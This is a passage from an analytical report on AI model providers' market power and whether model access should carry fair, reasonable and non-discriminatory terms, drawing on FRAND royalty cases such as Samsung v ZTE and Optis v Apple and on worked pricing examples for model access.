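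The lead has changed hands once in Menlo's estimates and has grown since, although people who doubt that any provider will become essential often point to how quickly the leader can change. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Google's rose from 7% to 21% before falling to 9%. Anthropic's share has risen every year, from 12% to 24%, 40% and now 55%. By this measure, Anthropic has passed 50%, the level below which American courts seldom find monopoly power.

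### Substitutes

A developer that loses access to a model needs another that can do the same job. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that cutting off a competitor may not work at present, because the leading models are converging and the competitor can switch to another. Scores from the research group Epoch AI support this. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general capability index, with Google's best model close behind.

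However, there are only a few of these providers, and they all sell applications. Brookings notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product, and that Google and OpenAI restrict the development of competing models. If each provider refused the same developer, that developer could not switch to another of them, however similar their models were.

A developer can avoid depending on a proprietary model by running its own copy of an open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag varies by task, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open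 Source AI* (2026) reports that both open and closed models can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that open models reach longer tasks about four months after closed ones.

Spending figures understate how much companies use open models. Menlo found that open models handled 19% of American companies' tokens in 2026 but accounted for only 4% of the spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the Menlo survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the spending, so the lower price of open models explains the whole difference.

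The same prices are also evidence against treating open models as substitutes. Companies send closed models 81% of their work despite paying more than five times as much per token, presumably because open models are not good enough for much of it or are harder to run. Some buyers also worry about where open models come from, since Chinese developers receive 89% of what American companies spend on them.

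Providers' pricing shows both market power and competition. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts once large customers have used up the tokens they bought, and OpenAI winning business by being more flexible. Kharazian found that the average price per token fell 21% in one month, and expects new entrants to push prices down further. SpaceXAI, one of those entrants, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in October.

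### Whether to act early

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) objects to regulators intervening in AI markets before anyone has shown harm. He mainly criticises antitrust action against partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, but his reasons also apply to duties to provide access. He argues that market shares in a young industry are a poor guide to the future, that free open-weight models threaten the leaders, and that specialised models leave room for many suppliers. His example is Nokia's Symbian, whose share of mobile operating systems fell from 37% in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google released Android.

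The example is less reassuring for developers than for consumers. When Android replaced Symbian, app developers had to deal with a new platform owner, Google, which the European Commission later found had abused the dominant position it gained. Barnett's evidence also stops at the end of 2025, before Anthropic's share of API spending passed half. But the open-weight competition he described has since become stronger. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

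Drexl and Kim, in *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, regard general-purpose models as a key input for other companies' innovation. They think ordinary competition enforcement may often come too late, so they support reforming the EU's Digital Markets Act. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, see strong competition now but want legal institutions to prevent a handful of companies from freezing the market.

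Much of this disagreement is about which mistake is harder to reverse. A duty imposed too early may discourage investment in models that nobody depends on, though the authority can repeal it. A duty imposed too late cannot bring back developers who have gone out of business. The current evidence favours Barnett on most applications, because developers have several good models to choose from. The evidence is less clear for products whose customers insist on the best model, such as coding tools, the main example.

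### A coding tool that loses one model

Cursor, a coding tool, lets its users choose between models from several companies. Tully and colleagues attribute part of its early success to this choice, which let users try Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as Anthropic released it. Suppose a similar tool has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month. It offers one open-weight model and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its users send 60% of their requests to Claude. Anthropic then withdraws Claude from the tool but continues to offer it in Claude Code.

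Claude is not essential to this tool under ETSI's definition, because the tool still runs without it. Claude also fails the *Bronner* test, because three alternatives remain. The outcome under Besanson and Celani's definition is harder to predict. The tool already works with the other models, so it needs little re-engineering, but its users may find the results worse.

Suppose a coding tool with $2 million in monthly revenue loses access to Claude, which handled 60% of its requests. If nearly all its customers switch to GPT-6 Astra within the tool and 5% cancel, the company loses $100,000 a month. If 40% leave for Claude Code, it loses $800,000 a month and may not survive. Usage before the withdrawal therefore does not show how much the tool depended on Claude.

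How easily a tool can switch models is also a poor guide to whether a model is essential. A contract-review company may need months to test a replacement for its only model, but its customers are lawyers who may never know which model it uses. The coding tool can switch in an afternoon, but its customers chose the model themselves and can move to a competitor that offers it.

According to Menlo's figures for the whole coding market, revenue from the model providers' own coding products grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Revenue from other companies' products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from nearly 80% to about 30%. The providers may have used their control of the models to hold rivals back, or they may simply have made better tools. Comparing companies that lost access to a model with companies that kept access to them all would help to decide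 between these explanations, but Menlo's figures do not separate the two groups.

### What would show that a model is essential

An authority would need to measure what happens to capable developers who do not have the model. It could follow developers who lost access, as Windsurf did, and compare them with similar companies that kept it. It would give the developers who lost access time to adapt to the best alternative available to them, excluding any model whose provider had also refused them. It could then compare the quality and cost of the work on the developers' own tasks, and count the customers who left.

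A model could reasonably be considered essential if, for a year, most otherwise viable developers in a given line of business could not cover their costs without it. One company's failure would not be enough evidence, because the company might have been badly run. A year is longer than the lag of six to seven months that Barry found in cybersecurity, so a lead that open-weight models soon closed would not count. The result would apply to only one kind of work, because a model could be essential for finding security flaws but easy to replace for summarising contracts.

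The provider could also replace the model within a year, so the finding would have to cover the provider's best available model at any given time rather than a named version such as Fable 5.2.

Patent owners sign ETSI's undertaking before anyone knows whether their patents will prove essential. A model provider could likewise settle terms now, by making a similar promise that would take effect only if an independent body found that developers depended on its models. Barnett's objection to acting on predictions would then be weaker, because the promise wouldn't bind the provider until someone had measured the dependence. Developers would still be unprotected during the year of measurement, unless the provider also agreed not to cut anyone off during that time.

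## How courts calculate a FRAND royalty

ETSI's policy sets no price, so when an SEP holder and an implementer cannot agree, a court may have to calculate one. Judges either look at what other companies have paid for similar patents, or estimate a total royalty for the standard and divide it among the patent owners. In two recent disputes, one over Samsung's phones and one over Apple's, courts working from much of the same evidence reached amounts hundreds of millions of dollars apart.

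### What the royalty should pay for

A FRAND royalty should compensate the patent owner for the value of the technology, but not for the bargaining power the owner gains when a standard makes the technology compulsory. Suppose a patented way of correcting errors saves phone makers 50 cents per phone compared with the best alternative. While a phone maker can still choose the alternative, it would pay at most 50 cents per phone for the patented technique. Once the standard requires that technique, the same company might pay $20 to stay in the market, even though the technique works no better.

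English courts calculate a FRAND royalty by asking what a willing licensor and a willing licensee would agree. In *Samsung Electronics Co, Ltd v ZTE Corporation*, Mr Justice Meade (2026) quotes the Court of Appeal, which called this an "idealised legal standard". In this imagined negotiation, the patent owner does not threaten an injunction to raise the price, and the phone maker does not delay to lower it. Real companies bargain as hard as they can, so a real licence fee is evidence of the FRAND rate but may be well above or below it.

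### Comparable licences

English courts prefer to start with licences that companies have already signed. They usually follow *Cimetidine*, an older case about drug patents, in which Lord Justice Lloyd told courts to find "the closest possible parallel" and not to dilute it with worse ones. In a dispute with a phone maker, the best parallel is usually a licence of the same patents to another phone maker. Licences that the phone maker has taken from other patent owners can also help, but the court then has to compare the size and quality of those owners' portfolios with the one in dispute.

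Many licences set one lump sum for several years of sales. Accountants "unpack" the sum into a rate per phone or a percentage of the price. Suppose a phone maker paid $60 million for 100 million phones it had already sold and 200 million it expected to sell. Dividing by all 300 million phones gives 20 cents each. But patent owners often accept less for past sales to get a deal signed. If this owner charged half price for them, the past phones count as 50 million, and dividing by the new total of 250 million gives a full rate of 24 cents.

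The court then adjusts this rate to the new dispute. If the owner in that dispute has half as many essential patents, of similar quality, the rate falls to 12 cents. For an implementer that expects to sell 150 million phones, the new lump sum is $18 million.

The written licence seldom contains everything the accountants need. It may not show how the parties valued past sales, or what the phone maker's own patents were worth if it licensed them in return. In *Optis v Apple*, Lord Justice Birss therefore separated comparability from reliability. A licence is comparable if the patents and the parties' situations are similar, and reliable if accountants can extract a trustworthy rate from it. Even a licence of exactly the right patents is of little use if nobody can tell how much of the lump sum was for past sales.

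One side may also have signed a licence under pressure. A court can correct for this, but Meade reasoned that the larger and less certain the correction, the weaker the case for using the licence at all.

### The top-down method

The alternative starts from the price of the device:

unit royalty = device price × total royalty rate × holder's share

The total royalty rate is the percentage of a device's price that all the owners of essential patents should receive together. Each owner's share is the fraction of those patents it owns. If the total rate is 5% and a phone's price is $200, the owners together receive $10 per phone, and an owner with 2% of the patents receives 20 cents.

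This method stops dozens of separate royalties from adding up to an excessive charge on each phone. Its main weakness is that nobody knows the right total. In a passage that Meade quotes, Birss listed the totals from earlier cases. A Japanese court adopted 5%, an American court 6% to 10%, and his own royalty in *Unwired Planet* implied 8.8%. The first judgment in another English case, *InterDigital v Lenovo*, implied 1%. Because the formula multiplies by the total, a tenfold difference in the total makes a tenfold difference in the royalty. A court can estimate the total from existing licences, but then the method depends on the comparables it was supposed to replace.

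The holder's share is easier to estimate, but it is still far from certain because owners declare many patents that turn out not to be essential. English courts therefore use the top-down method mostly as a check. For example, a proposed royalty is plainly too high if it implies that patent owners together should take half the price of every phone.

### Component or whole device

The parties often disagree about which price the formula should multiply. Phone makers have argued for the price of the smallest saleable component that uses the patents, typically the chip that handles the radio connection. A phone's price also reflects its camera, screen and brand, to which the SEP holder contributed nothing. Patent owners answer that mobile connections make the whole phone more valuable, and that a chip's price may not include the value of the inventions it implements.

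The same royalty can be expressed as a percentage of different bases. A total royalty of $13.60 is 8% of the price of a $170 phone or 68% of the price of a $20 chip. In practice the base matters because people carry a familiar percentage over from one base to another. If they applied 8% to the chip, the owners of all the patents would share only $1.60.

If the royalty is a percentage of each phone's actual price, makers of expensive phones pay more for the same patents. Without a cap, the 0.41% that Optis proposed to Apple would be $4.10 on a $1,000 iPhone and 70 cents on a $170 phone. In an earlier case involving ASUS, published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), the Munich court thought it unfair to charge the maker of an expensive branded product more for the same standard functionality. It now bases the royalty on a typical price for each kind of device.

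English courts have rejected the way Apple used component prices as the royalty base, and have mostly dealt with expensive phones by setting a fixed dollar royalty per device. The Court of Appeal did this for Apple because Apple's high prices do not come from the standards. According to Bristows' *Stop press UK Court of Appeal overturns and re-decides FRAND royalty*, the court confirmed that either a fixed royalty or a percentage can be FRAND.

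### Munich's calculation for Samsung and ZTE

Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE licensed their patents to each other in 2021. The licence ran until the end of 2023, and ZTE promised not to sue over sales in 2024. The two companies agreed that they should renew it and that Samsung, which sells far more phones, should pay the difference in value. But according to the High Court's *Press Summary Samsung v. ZTE* (2026), Samsung argued for a payment of at most $200 million and ZTE for $731 million. Courts in Munich, London and Chongqing ruled on 30 April and 1 May 2026.

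In *Bestimmung der Angemessenheit von FRAND-Lizenzraten* (2026), the Munich court (LG München I) assessed whether ZTE's latest offer fell within an acceptable range, but did not set a price. Samsung could not rely on a FRAND defence if it had refused an offer within that range. The court found no suitable comparable licence, so it used the top-down method to set a midpoint, for the first time in a case about a single owner's patents. JUVE Patent's *Standard essential patents* reports that the same judges had earlier called the method problematic.

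| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty for all patents in the standard | $170 × 8% | $13.60 per device |
| ZTE's share | $13.60 × 5.7% | $0.7752 per device |
| All devices | $0.7752 × 1,441 million | $1,117.1 million |
| Volume discount of 30% | × 0.7 | $781.9 million |
| Conduct uplift of 10% | × 1.1 | $860.1 million |
| Value of Samsung's patents to ZTE | − $134.1 million | $726.0 million (midpoint) |
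| Room for negotiation | × 1.1 | $798.6 million (ceiling) |

The 1,441 million devices are the 356 million 5G products that Samsung had sold by the end of 2023 and the 1,085 million that both sides expected it to sell from 2024 to 2028.

The 30% discount and the 10% uplift are multiplied together. The judgment's midpoint of $726,038,664 is exactly the result of multiplying by 0.7 and then by 1.1, whereas a net 20% discount would give $759.6 million.

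Each input can be disputed. The court puts the price of an ordinary phone between $150 and $200, and it chose $170 because Samsung sells many premium models. The midpoint would be about $625 million at $150 and about $878 million at $200. The total royalty rate affects the result more. The court had found in earlier cases that patent owners argued for about 8% and phone makers for about 4%, and it chose 8%. At 4%, the midpoint would fall to about $296 million. The 5.7% share, however, came from Samsung's own expert.

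The parties also disagreed about geography, because ZTE has most of its patents in China while Samsung makes most of its phones in South Korea. Samsung's expert divided ZTE's patents in each country by everyone's patents worldwide. In the court's example, ten ZTE patents in South Africa, out of 58,471 patents worldwide, would yield a royalty of about a hundredth of a cent per phone. ZTE's expert instead divided ZTE's patents in a region by everyone's patents in that region, which raised ZTE's share for Europe from 1.5% to 4.1%. The court preferred ZTE's approach but made no adjustment, because its $170 price already reflected regional differences and ZTE had over 400 patents in South Korea.

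The two percentage adjustments rest on less evidence. The court gave the 30% discount because Samsung is one of the world's largest phone makers and would pay a very large sum. It added 10% because of how Samsung had negotiated. This increase is hard to reconcile with the aim of paying for the technology's value, because Samsung's conduct in negotiations does not change how useful ZTE's inventions are. It makes more sense as a deterrent to hold-out, but English courts deal with hold-out separately, by deciding whether to grant an injunction.

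Samsung's conduct also lowered the ceiling. The court ordinarily accepts offers up to 50% above its midpoint, but here it allowed only 10%, largely because Samsung had already paid ZTE $277.3 million. ZTE's offer for the five years was still below the ceiling, so the court granted the injunction.

The judges then described the rate they would set if that were their job. They kept the price, the total rate, the share and both percentage adjustments. But they counted fewer of the phones sold before 2024, to allow for the risk that the London court was right about what the 2021 licence covered. They also cut the value of Samsung's patents by 20%, which raised the payment by about $27 million. Counting half of the earlier phones, for example, would give about $647 million. The court rounded its own result down to $640 million.

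### Why London, Chongqing and Munich differed

| | London | Chongqing | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $392 million | $731 million | $640 million if it had set a rate; ceiling of $798.6 million |
| Period | Five years | 2024 to 2029, plus 5G for 2019 to 2023 | 2024 to 2028, plus 5G devices sold earlier |
| Main evidence | ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple | The 2021 licence for 2G to 4G; a top-down calculation and Nokia's licence to Samsung for 5G | Top-down calculation |
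| Did the 2021 licence cover 5G phones? | Largely | Not their 5G functions | No |
| Had Samsung already paid for 2024? | Yes | No | No |

Chongqing's licence lasts six years, a year longer than the other two. Scaling its $731 million down to five years gives $609 million, but this is probably too low, because the payment for 5G sales before 2024 would not shrink. A settlement proposal from the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, is a better guide. *Continued FRAND Divergence* (Al-Marzoog, Reiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court suggested $640 million for a licence until the end of 2028 or $730 million until the end of 2029. If the extra year is worth $90 million, Chongqing's award comes to $641 million for five years, almost the same as Munich's. However, the proposal is weak independent evidence, because the court gave no reasons and seems to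 have taken its figures from Munich and Chongqing.

The London award is therefore roughly $220 million to $250 million lower than the others for a licence of about the same length. That licence also covers some patents unrelated to mobile networks, which would, if anything, make it more expensive.

Much of the gap appears to come from the 2021 contract. Meade held that the contract had largely licensed 5G during its term and that Samsung owed nothing more for 2024. Munich and Chongqing disagreed on both points. Munich's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. Its rate after the two percentage adjustments is about 60 cents per device, and Samsung's expected sales average 217 million devices a year, so removing 2024 lowers the midpoint by about $130 million. Munich also calculated that under Samsung's reading of the 5G clause, Samsung would owe royalties on only a quarter of the earlier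 devices, which lowers the midpoint by another $159 million.

The midpoint would then be about $437 million, not far from London's $392 million. The comparison is approximate because London's licence does not cover exactly the same period, but it suggests that the courts disagreed more about what Samsung had already paid for than about the value of ZTE's patents.

The three courts reached these values from very different evidence. ZTE had negotiated its licences with Samsung and Apple after American sanctions had crippled its phone business, and it had told both companies that it would accept less for a quick deal. All three courts thought this had lowered the price. Munich discarded both licences, arguing that a company should not have to repeat a bad bargain forever. Chongqing discarded the Apple licence but used the Samsung one for the older standards, with an allowance for ZTE's position.

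Meade used the Apple licence and corrected it. He estimated how much more Apple would have paid if ZTE had not given a discount for one of its first licences and had obtained full value for its 5G patents. He then estimated how heavily ZTE had discounted past sales, and used this in the unpacking. Comparative Patent Remedies (2026) puts the overall increase at 21%. Meade acknowledged that part of this was subjective. He tried different values in a spreadsheet supplied by the parties, and chose values that seemed right both individually and in total.

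Courts disagreed about whether to use Nokia's licence to Samsung as a comparable. Meade rejected it because Nokia had much stronger patents than ZTE and a reputation for suing, so Samsung had probably paid partly to avoid injunctions. The Chongqing court accepted it because the companies had reached it without litigation, according to ip fray's *Chinese ZTE v. Samsung FRAND judgment* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since a company may agree to a licence before any lawsuit is filed and still be paying partly to avoid one.

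Chongqing also reached a total near Munich's, but with a different calculation. It credited ZTE with 7.7% of the 5G patents, which in Munich's formula would raise the royalty by about a third, to $1.05 per device. But for 2024 onward it attributed only 70% of a 5G phone's mobile technology to 5G itself, and it applied a regional discount, which the published judgment redacts. If ip fray's account of the formula is right, the other figures imply that the discount removed at least a third of the 5G rate.

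The 7.7% is an average from ten reports that counted declared patent families. China IPR's *Measuring FRAND Value in ZTE v. Samsung* (2026) objects that the court treated these counts as a measure of strength without examining the patents' quality. An economist testifying for Samsung in London said such counts have "little explanatory power" for a portfolio's value. The objection has merit because many declared patents are not essential, but Munich's share also came from counting patents.

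The $731 million figure came from an offer ZTE made in October 2024. The Chongqing court was reportedly the first to accept a patent owner's offer in a worldwide rate-setting case (Cleary Gottlieb, *UK and Chinese Courts Reach Divergent FRAND Determinations in Samsung-ZTE Dispute*, 2026). An owner can offer less than the most a court would allow, so the award shows that the judges found $731 million acceptable, not necessarily that they would have chosen it themselves.

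### Optis v Apple

The London courts have had even more trouble with Optis's claim against Apple, although the patent issues were easier to resolve than the rest. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*, earlier trials and appeals established that all seven patents Optis chose to sue on were valid and six were essential and infringed. Apple then agreed to take a licence on whatever terms the court set.

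| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Optis sues Apple in London | |
| May 2023 | Mr Justice Marcus Smith sets the terms of a worldwide licence | $56.43 million plus interest |
| May 2025 | The Court of Appeal replaces his figure | $502 million plus interest |
| June and July 2026 | The Supreme Court hears Apple's appeal | |
| 2 December 2026 | The Supreme Court sets aside both awards, in [2026] UKSC 40 | A new trial judge will decide |

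#### The trial award

Marcus Smith, the judge in Optis's case against Apple, rejected the evidence of both sides' accountants and refused to convert the lump sums in existing licences into rates per phone. Instead, he averaged the lump sums from 19 licences, 18 of them Apple's, as Solicitors Journal's *Optis v Apple* explains. This gave him an estimate of what Apple should pay for all the essential patents together, and he awarded Optis 0.38% of it, or $5.13 million a year. He charged Apple for five years of the new licence and six years of past sales, a total of $56.43 million.

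According to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026), the parties and their experts first learned of the judge's method from a draft of the judgment. The Supreme Court wrote that he "had set up the valuation task to fail".

Lump sums are poor figures to average because they depend on how many phones each company sells. A company that pays $10 million for 10 million phones pays $1 per phone, while one that pays $20 million for 200 million phones pays 10 cents. The Google licence covered far fewer phones than Apple's, so it counted for much less in the average than it should have.

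Averaging also failed for the more general reason that it reduces random error but does not correct distortions with a specific cause. When several people measure the same table, some read slightly high and others slightly low, so their errors tend to cancel out. But if three fair licences imply 10 cents a phone and a fourth, signed under duress, implies 50 cents, the average is 20 cents, double the fair rate. Marcus Smith hoped that distortions in opposite directions would cancel out. The Supreme Court called this irrational because he had no evidence that they did.

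Apple's licence from Qualcomm was the clearest case of pressure on the buyer. Apple needed Qualcomm's 5G chips for iPhones it was about to launch, and Qualcomm refused to supply them unless Apple accepted its licence terms. Qualcomm had Apple "over a barrel", according to the judgment quoted in Comparative Patent Remedies. Marcus Smith recognised that the licence's rate was not FRAND and that it made an enormous difference to his average. He kept the licence anyway but replaced its rate with a number that the Supreme Court found completely arbitrary.

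Apple had pushed other prices down. It insisted on negotiating patent by patent, which is hardly practical for a large portfolio. It also based royalties on the smallest saleable component and left out the standard's value to the implementer. Marcus Smith found that neither practice was FRAND, but concluded that Apple's delay had not caused patent owners to accept less than a FRAND rate. The Supreme Court disagreed with that conclusion, so most of Apple's licences were also unreliable, mostly in Apple's favour.

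#### The appeal

Optis wanted the Court of Appeal to start from its own licence to Google or from Qualcomm's licence to Apple, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case*. The court restored the accountants' evidence and converted the licences to a common scale, the dollars per phone that each implied for a 0.38% share of the patents. It treated the Google licence and several of Apple's as the best comparables, while recognising that pressure had affected them.

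Birss started from a rate of $0.27 per device and considered reducing it to $0.20, $0.15 or $0.10. He chose $0.15 because he thought $0.10 was too far below the Google licence and $0.20 was too high, since at that rate the owners of all the patents together would receive more than $50 per phone. Apple's sales from 2013 to 2027, about 3.3 billion devices, brought the total to $502 million. Each five-cent change in the rate would have changed that total by about $167 million. Interest was expected to raise the total to more than $700 million (Kluwer Patent Blog, *Back to First Principles*, 2025).

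The same volume helps explain why the award rose ninefold. Marcus Smith's $5.13 million a year comes to about 2.3 cents per device, and the Court of Appeal's rate was more than six times as high. The Court of Appeal also charged for about 15 years of sales instead of 11. The awards imply a total royalty for everyone's patents of about $6 per device at trial and about $40 on appeal. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) highlighted the $40 figure after the Supreme Court hearing. That is about 4% of the price of a $1,000 iPhone, but would be almost a quarter of the price of a $170 phone.

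#### What the Supreme Court sent back

The Supreme Court agreed that the method used at trial was fatally flawed, but it thought the Court of Appeal should not have relied on the Google licence. Most of Optis's other licences were with small companies it could pressure, and the trial judge had found that Optis signed them to create evidence for this case. The rates in those licences were so high that no phone maker could stay in business if every patent owner charged as much.

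Marcus Smith thought Google might be different because a company of its size could protect its own interests. The Supreme Court replied that Google sells few phones compared with Apple. If fighting a patent owner costs $20 million and would save $10 million in royalties, even a very rich company does better to pay. Google could therefore have acted rationally in paying more than the fair value of the patents.

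A different trial judge will now recalculate the royalty. The Court of Appeal had thought, based on a comparison with Google, that even Apple's licences with the highest implied rates would give too low a result. Without that comparison, those licences are probably the best starting point, because Apple's tactics appear to have depressed their rates least.

The new judge must also reconsider the payment for past sales. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier ruling that the six-year limitation period does not affect that payment. Comparative Patent Remedies predicts an award between $56 million and $502 million. The parties are still almost $450 million apart nearly eight years after Optis sued.

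### How determinate "reasonable" is

Courts accept that more than one royalty can be FRAND. In England, the patent owner may insist on the top of the range. In Munich, the range ordinarily runs from 50% below the midpoint to 50% above it. For Samsung and ZTE, that would be $363 million to $1,089 million, which includes the London court's figure of $392 million. But the Munich judges saw the gap between the London and Chongqing figures as proof that rate-setting cases fail by their own standards.

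American juries have also been inconsistent about Optis and Apple. In a parallel Texas case about infringement damages, Optis won $506 million in 2020 and $300 million at a retrial. An appeal court threw out the second award, and Optis then lost altogether, according to ip fray's *Apple’s Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026).

A court can identify many unreasonable royalties without knowing the exact value of the patents. It can reject a royalty that would put every phone maker out of business if all patent owners charged it, or a price that a supplier obtained by withholding chips before a product launch. It can also correct errors in calculation, such as averaging lump-sum payments without accounting for the number of phones each payment covered.

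Within the remaining range, the royalty depends on choices that reasonable judges make differently, such as whether to correct a distorted licence or discard it. The range should be narrower where an owner has recently licensed the same patents to several similar companies, none of them under pressure. Samsung and Apple were in court partly because no such set of licences existed.

The parties could further narrow what a court has to decide by agreeing in advance on the unit of charge, the treatment of past use and the kinds of licence that count as evidence. A model provider that promised "reasonable" prices in terms as general as ETSI's would leave a court with as much to decide as ETSI's terms do.

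## What a fair and reasonable price for model access would be

A court could calculate a FRAND price for model access, and some of its evidence would be better than what patent courts have. It would first have to choose what the price should pay for. In the invented example below, that choice moves the price from $5 to $8 per million tokens. It also determines whether a competing application survives and how much the provider earns towards its next model.

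### What changes from patents to models

Licensing one more phone costs a patent owner nothing, but a model provider loses money on any token it sells for less than the cost of computing it. The price of model access therefore has a natural floor that a royalty lacks, and that floor rises when processors are scarce. If a provider's servers are full and another customer would pay $7 per million tokens, serving a developer means giving up that $7, even if the hardware and electricity cost only $3. If a court fixed the price at $3, customers would also send more requests than the servers could handle, and someone would have to decide which customers wait.

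The top-down method does not help set a price for model access. A contract-review product can run on a single model, so there is no combined fee to divide among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Evidence also goes out of date faster. A court that copied the price from a contract for Fable 5.2's predecessor would overcharge by 25%.

A judge can look up the list prices of rival models, whereas patent licences are usually confidential. A fair comparison uses the price of a completed task rather than the price per token, because models may need different numbers of tokens for the same work. A task with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens that costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2 would cost $1.25 on GPT-6 Astra at the September prices. But if Astra needed 20% fewer tokens for that task, it would also cost $1.00. Large customers' discounts remain secret, so a court would have to order the companies to disclose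 those contracts, as it does with patent licences.

### Three prices for one model

Suppose a provider sells access to a model and also sells its own coding tool, which runs on the same model. The figures are invented averages per million tokens.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of serving the model | $3 |
| Share of the cost of training it | $2 |
| What the provider's own tool earns | $12 |
| The tool's other costs, such as sales and support | $4 |

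Under cost recovery, the price covers serving and a share of training, so a developer pays $3 for serving and $2 for training, or $5 per million tokens. The training share is the uncertain part because it depends on a sales forecast. If a model cost $2 billion to train and processes 1,000 trillion tokens before it is replaced, its training cost is $2 per million tokens. If a rival's new release halves those sales, the training cost rises to $4 and the price should have been $7.

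The second rule is the efficient component pricing rule, which economists developed for networks whose owners compete with their own customers. The owner charges the cost of supplying the customer plus the profit it loses when that customer takes a sale from it. The provider earns $12 − $4 − $3 = $5 on its own tool before training costs, so the access price is $3 + $5 = $8. The price includes no separate charge for training because the provider has already spent that money and has to recover it from the $5.

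This rule assumes that every sale of the competing tool replaces a sale of the provider's. If half of the competitor's users would never have bought the provider's tool, the provider gives up only $2.50 and the price falls to $5.50. A court would need evidence of how many of the competitor's customers would otherwise have bought the provider's tool, and the two companies would disagree about the number.

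The third rule bases the price on comparable contracts, as English courts prefer to do for patents. If two developers with similar volumes pay $6 and $7 for the same model at the same speed, a court might set the price at $6.50. This method requires no estimate of training costs, but the resulting price reflects whatever bargaining power shaped those contracts.

### Whether a competing tool survives

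An imputation test checks whether the provider's own tool would still cover its costs if it paid the same price for access as competitors do. The result also applies to an equally efficient competitor, meaning one that earns $12 and has $4 in costs besides access.

| Rule | Access price | Competitor's margin at $12 | Tool price if competition removes the margin | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
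| Cost recovery | $5 | $3 | $9 | $2 |
| Comparable contracts | $6.50 | $1.50 | $10.50 | $3.50 |
| Efficient component pricing | $8 | $0 | $12 | $5 |

An equally efficient competitor survives at all three prices, though at $8 it only breaks even. The efficient component price is the highest price that passes the test, since both calculations are $12 − $4. At an access price of $10, the competitor would lose $2 on every million tokens.

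Defenders of the $8 price point out that it lets in only competitors that are more efficient than the provider. A company with other costs of $3 earns $1 at that price, whereas at $5 even a company with other costs of $6 makes a profit. But a start-up usually has higher costs than an established company in its first years, so the rule may exclude companies that would have become more efficient later. The rule also protects the provider's existing profits. If the provider could raise its tool's price to $20 because users had no alternative, the access price would rise to $16.

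A price taken from a comparable contract can fail the test. A legal-software company that earns $20 per million tokens can comfortably pay $9, and it does not compete with the provider. If a court used that company's contract to set the price for a coding tool, the coding tool would lose $1 per million tokens. The customers compared therefore need similar businesses as well as similar volumes.

Subscriptions complicate the calculation because their revenue per token changes with use. Suppose the provider sells its tool for $120 a month and the average subscriber uses 10 million tokens, which gives the $12 per million. If use rises to 15 million tokens, revenue falls to $8 per million. With other costs still at $4 per million, the highest access price that passes is now $4 per million, so even the cost-recovery price fails. A provider can therefore squeeze its competitors without changing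 its published prices, by letting its own subscribers use more.

### Paying for the next model

The right-hand columns of the table show what happens if competition between tools removes their margins. At an access price of $5, the tool's price falls from $12 to $9. The provider then keeps $2 per million tokens for training, whether it sells access or its own tool. That exactly covers the cost of training this model and leaves nothing for models that fail. If only one in every two such models sells, its revenue has to cover the training of both, so the provider needs $4 per million tokens for training and an access price of $7.

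A provider must also trust that the price will last. Once a model exists, an authority could cut the price to $3 and the provider would still be better off selling access than shutting down the servers. A provider that expects this will spend less on training or not train a model at all. An authority that chooses cost recovery would therefore have to commit to a pricing method before training starts, including how it counts the cost of failed models.

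At $8 the provider earns as much from a competitor's sale as from its own, so it has as much reason to invest as it did without the rule. But users gain very little, because the price of the tool stays at $12 unless a more efficient competitor enters the market. Nobody knows how much of the difference between $5 and $8 providers need to keep investing. They also invest to avoid losing customers to one another, and would still do so at a lower price, but some projects that are worth attempting at $8 would not be at $5.

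### The EU's price for Google's search data

The EU recently had to choose between these approaches for another digital input, search data. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share this data with other search engines on FRAND terms. It covers what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. The data helps a search engine most with rare queries, which a small company seldom receives.

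The duty has applied since 7 March 2024. Google opened a licensing programme the day before, at prices that rose with the buyer's revenue, from €3 to €9 per thousand unique queries. It later added a €1.50 rate for the smallest companies. According to the trade publication PPC Land, which reviewed most of the European Commission's published reasoning, the full dataset for one quarter cost the largest buyers about €9.9 million, or nearly €40 million a year. Only one company took a licence, and it bought just a sample.

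The price was probably not the only reason. Google's privacy filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, so a buyer might have turned the dataset down even at a much lower price.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a specification decision that sets out how Google must comply. Such decisions clarify a duty and carry no fine, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

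#### How the Commission set the price

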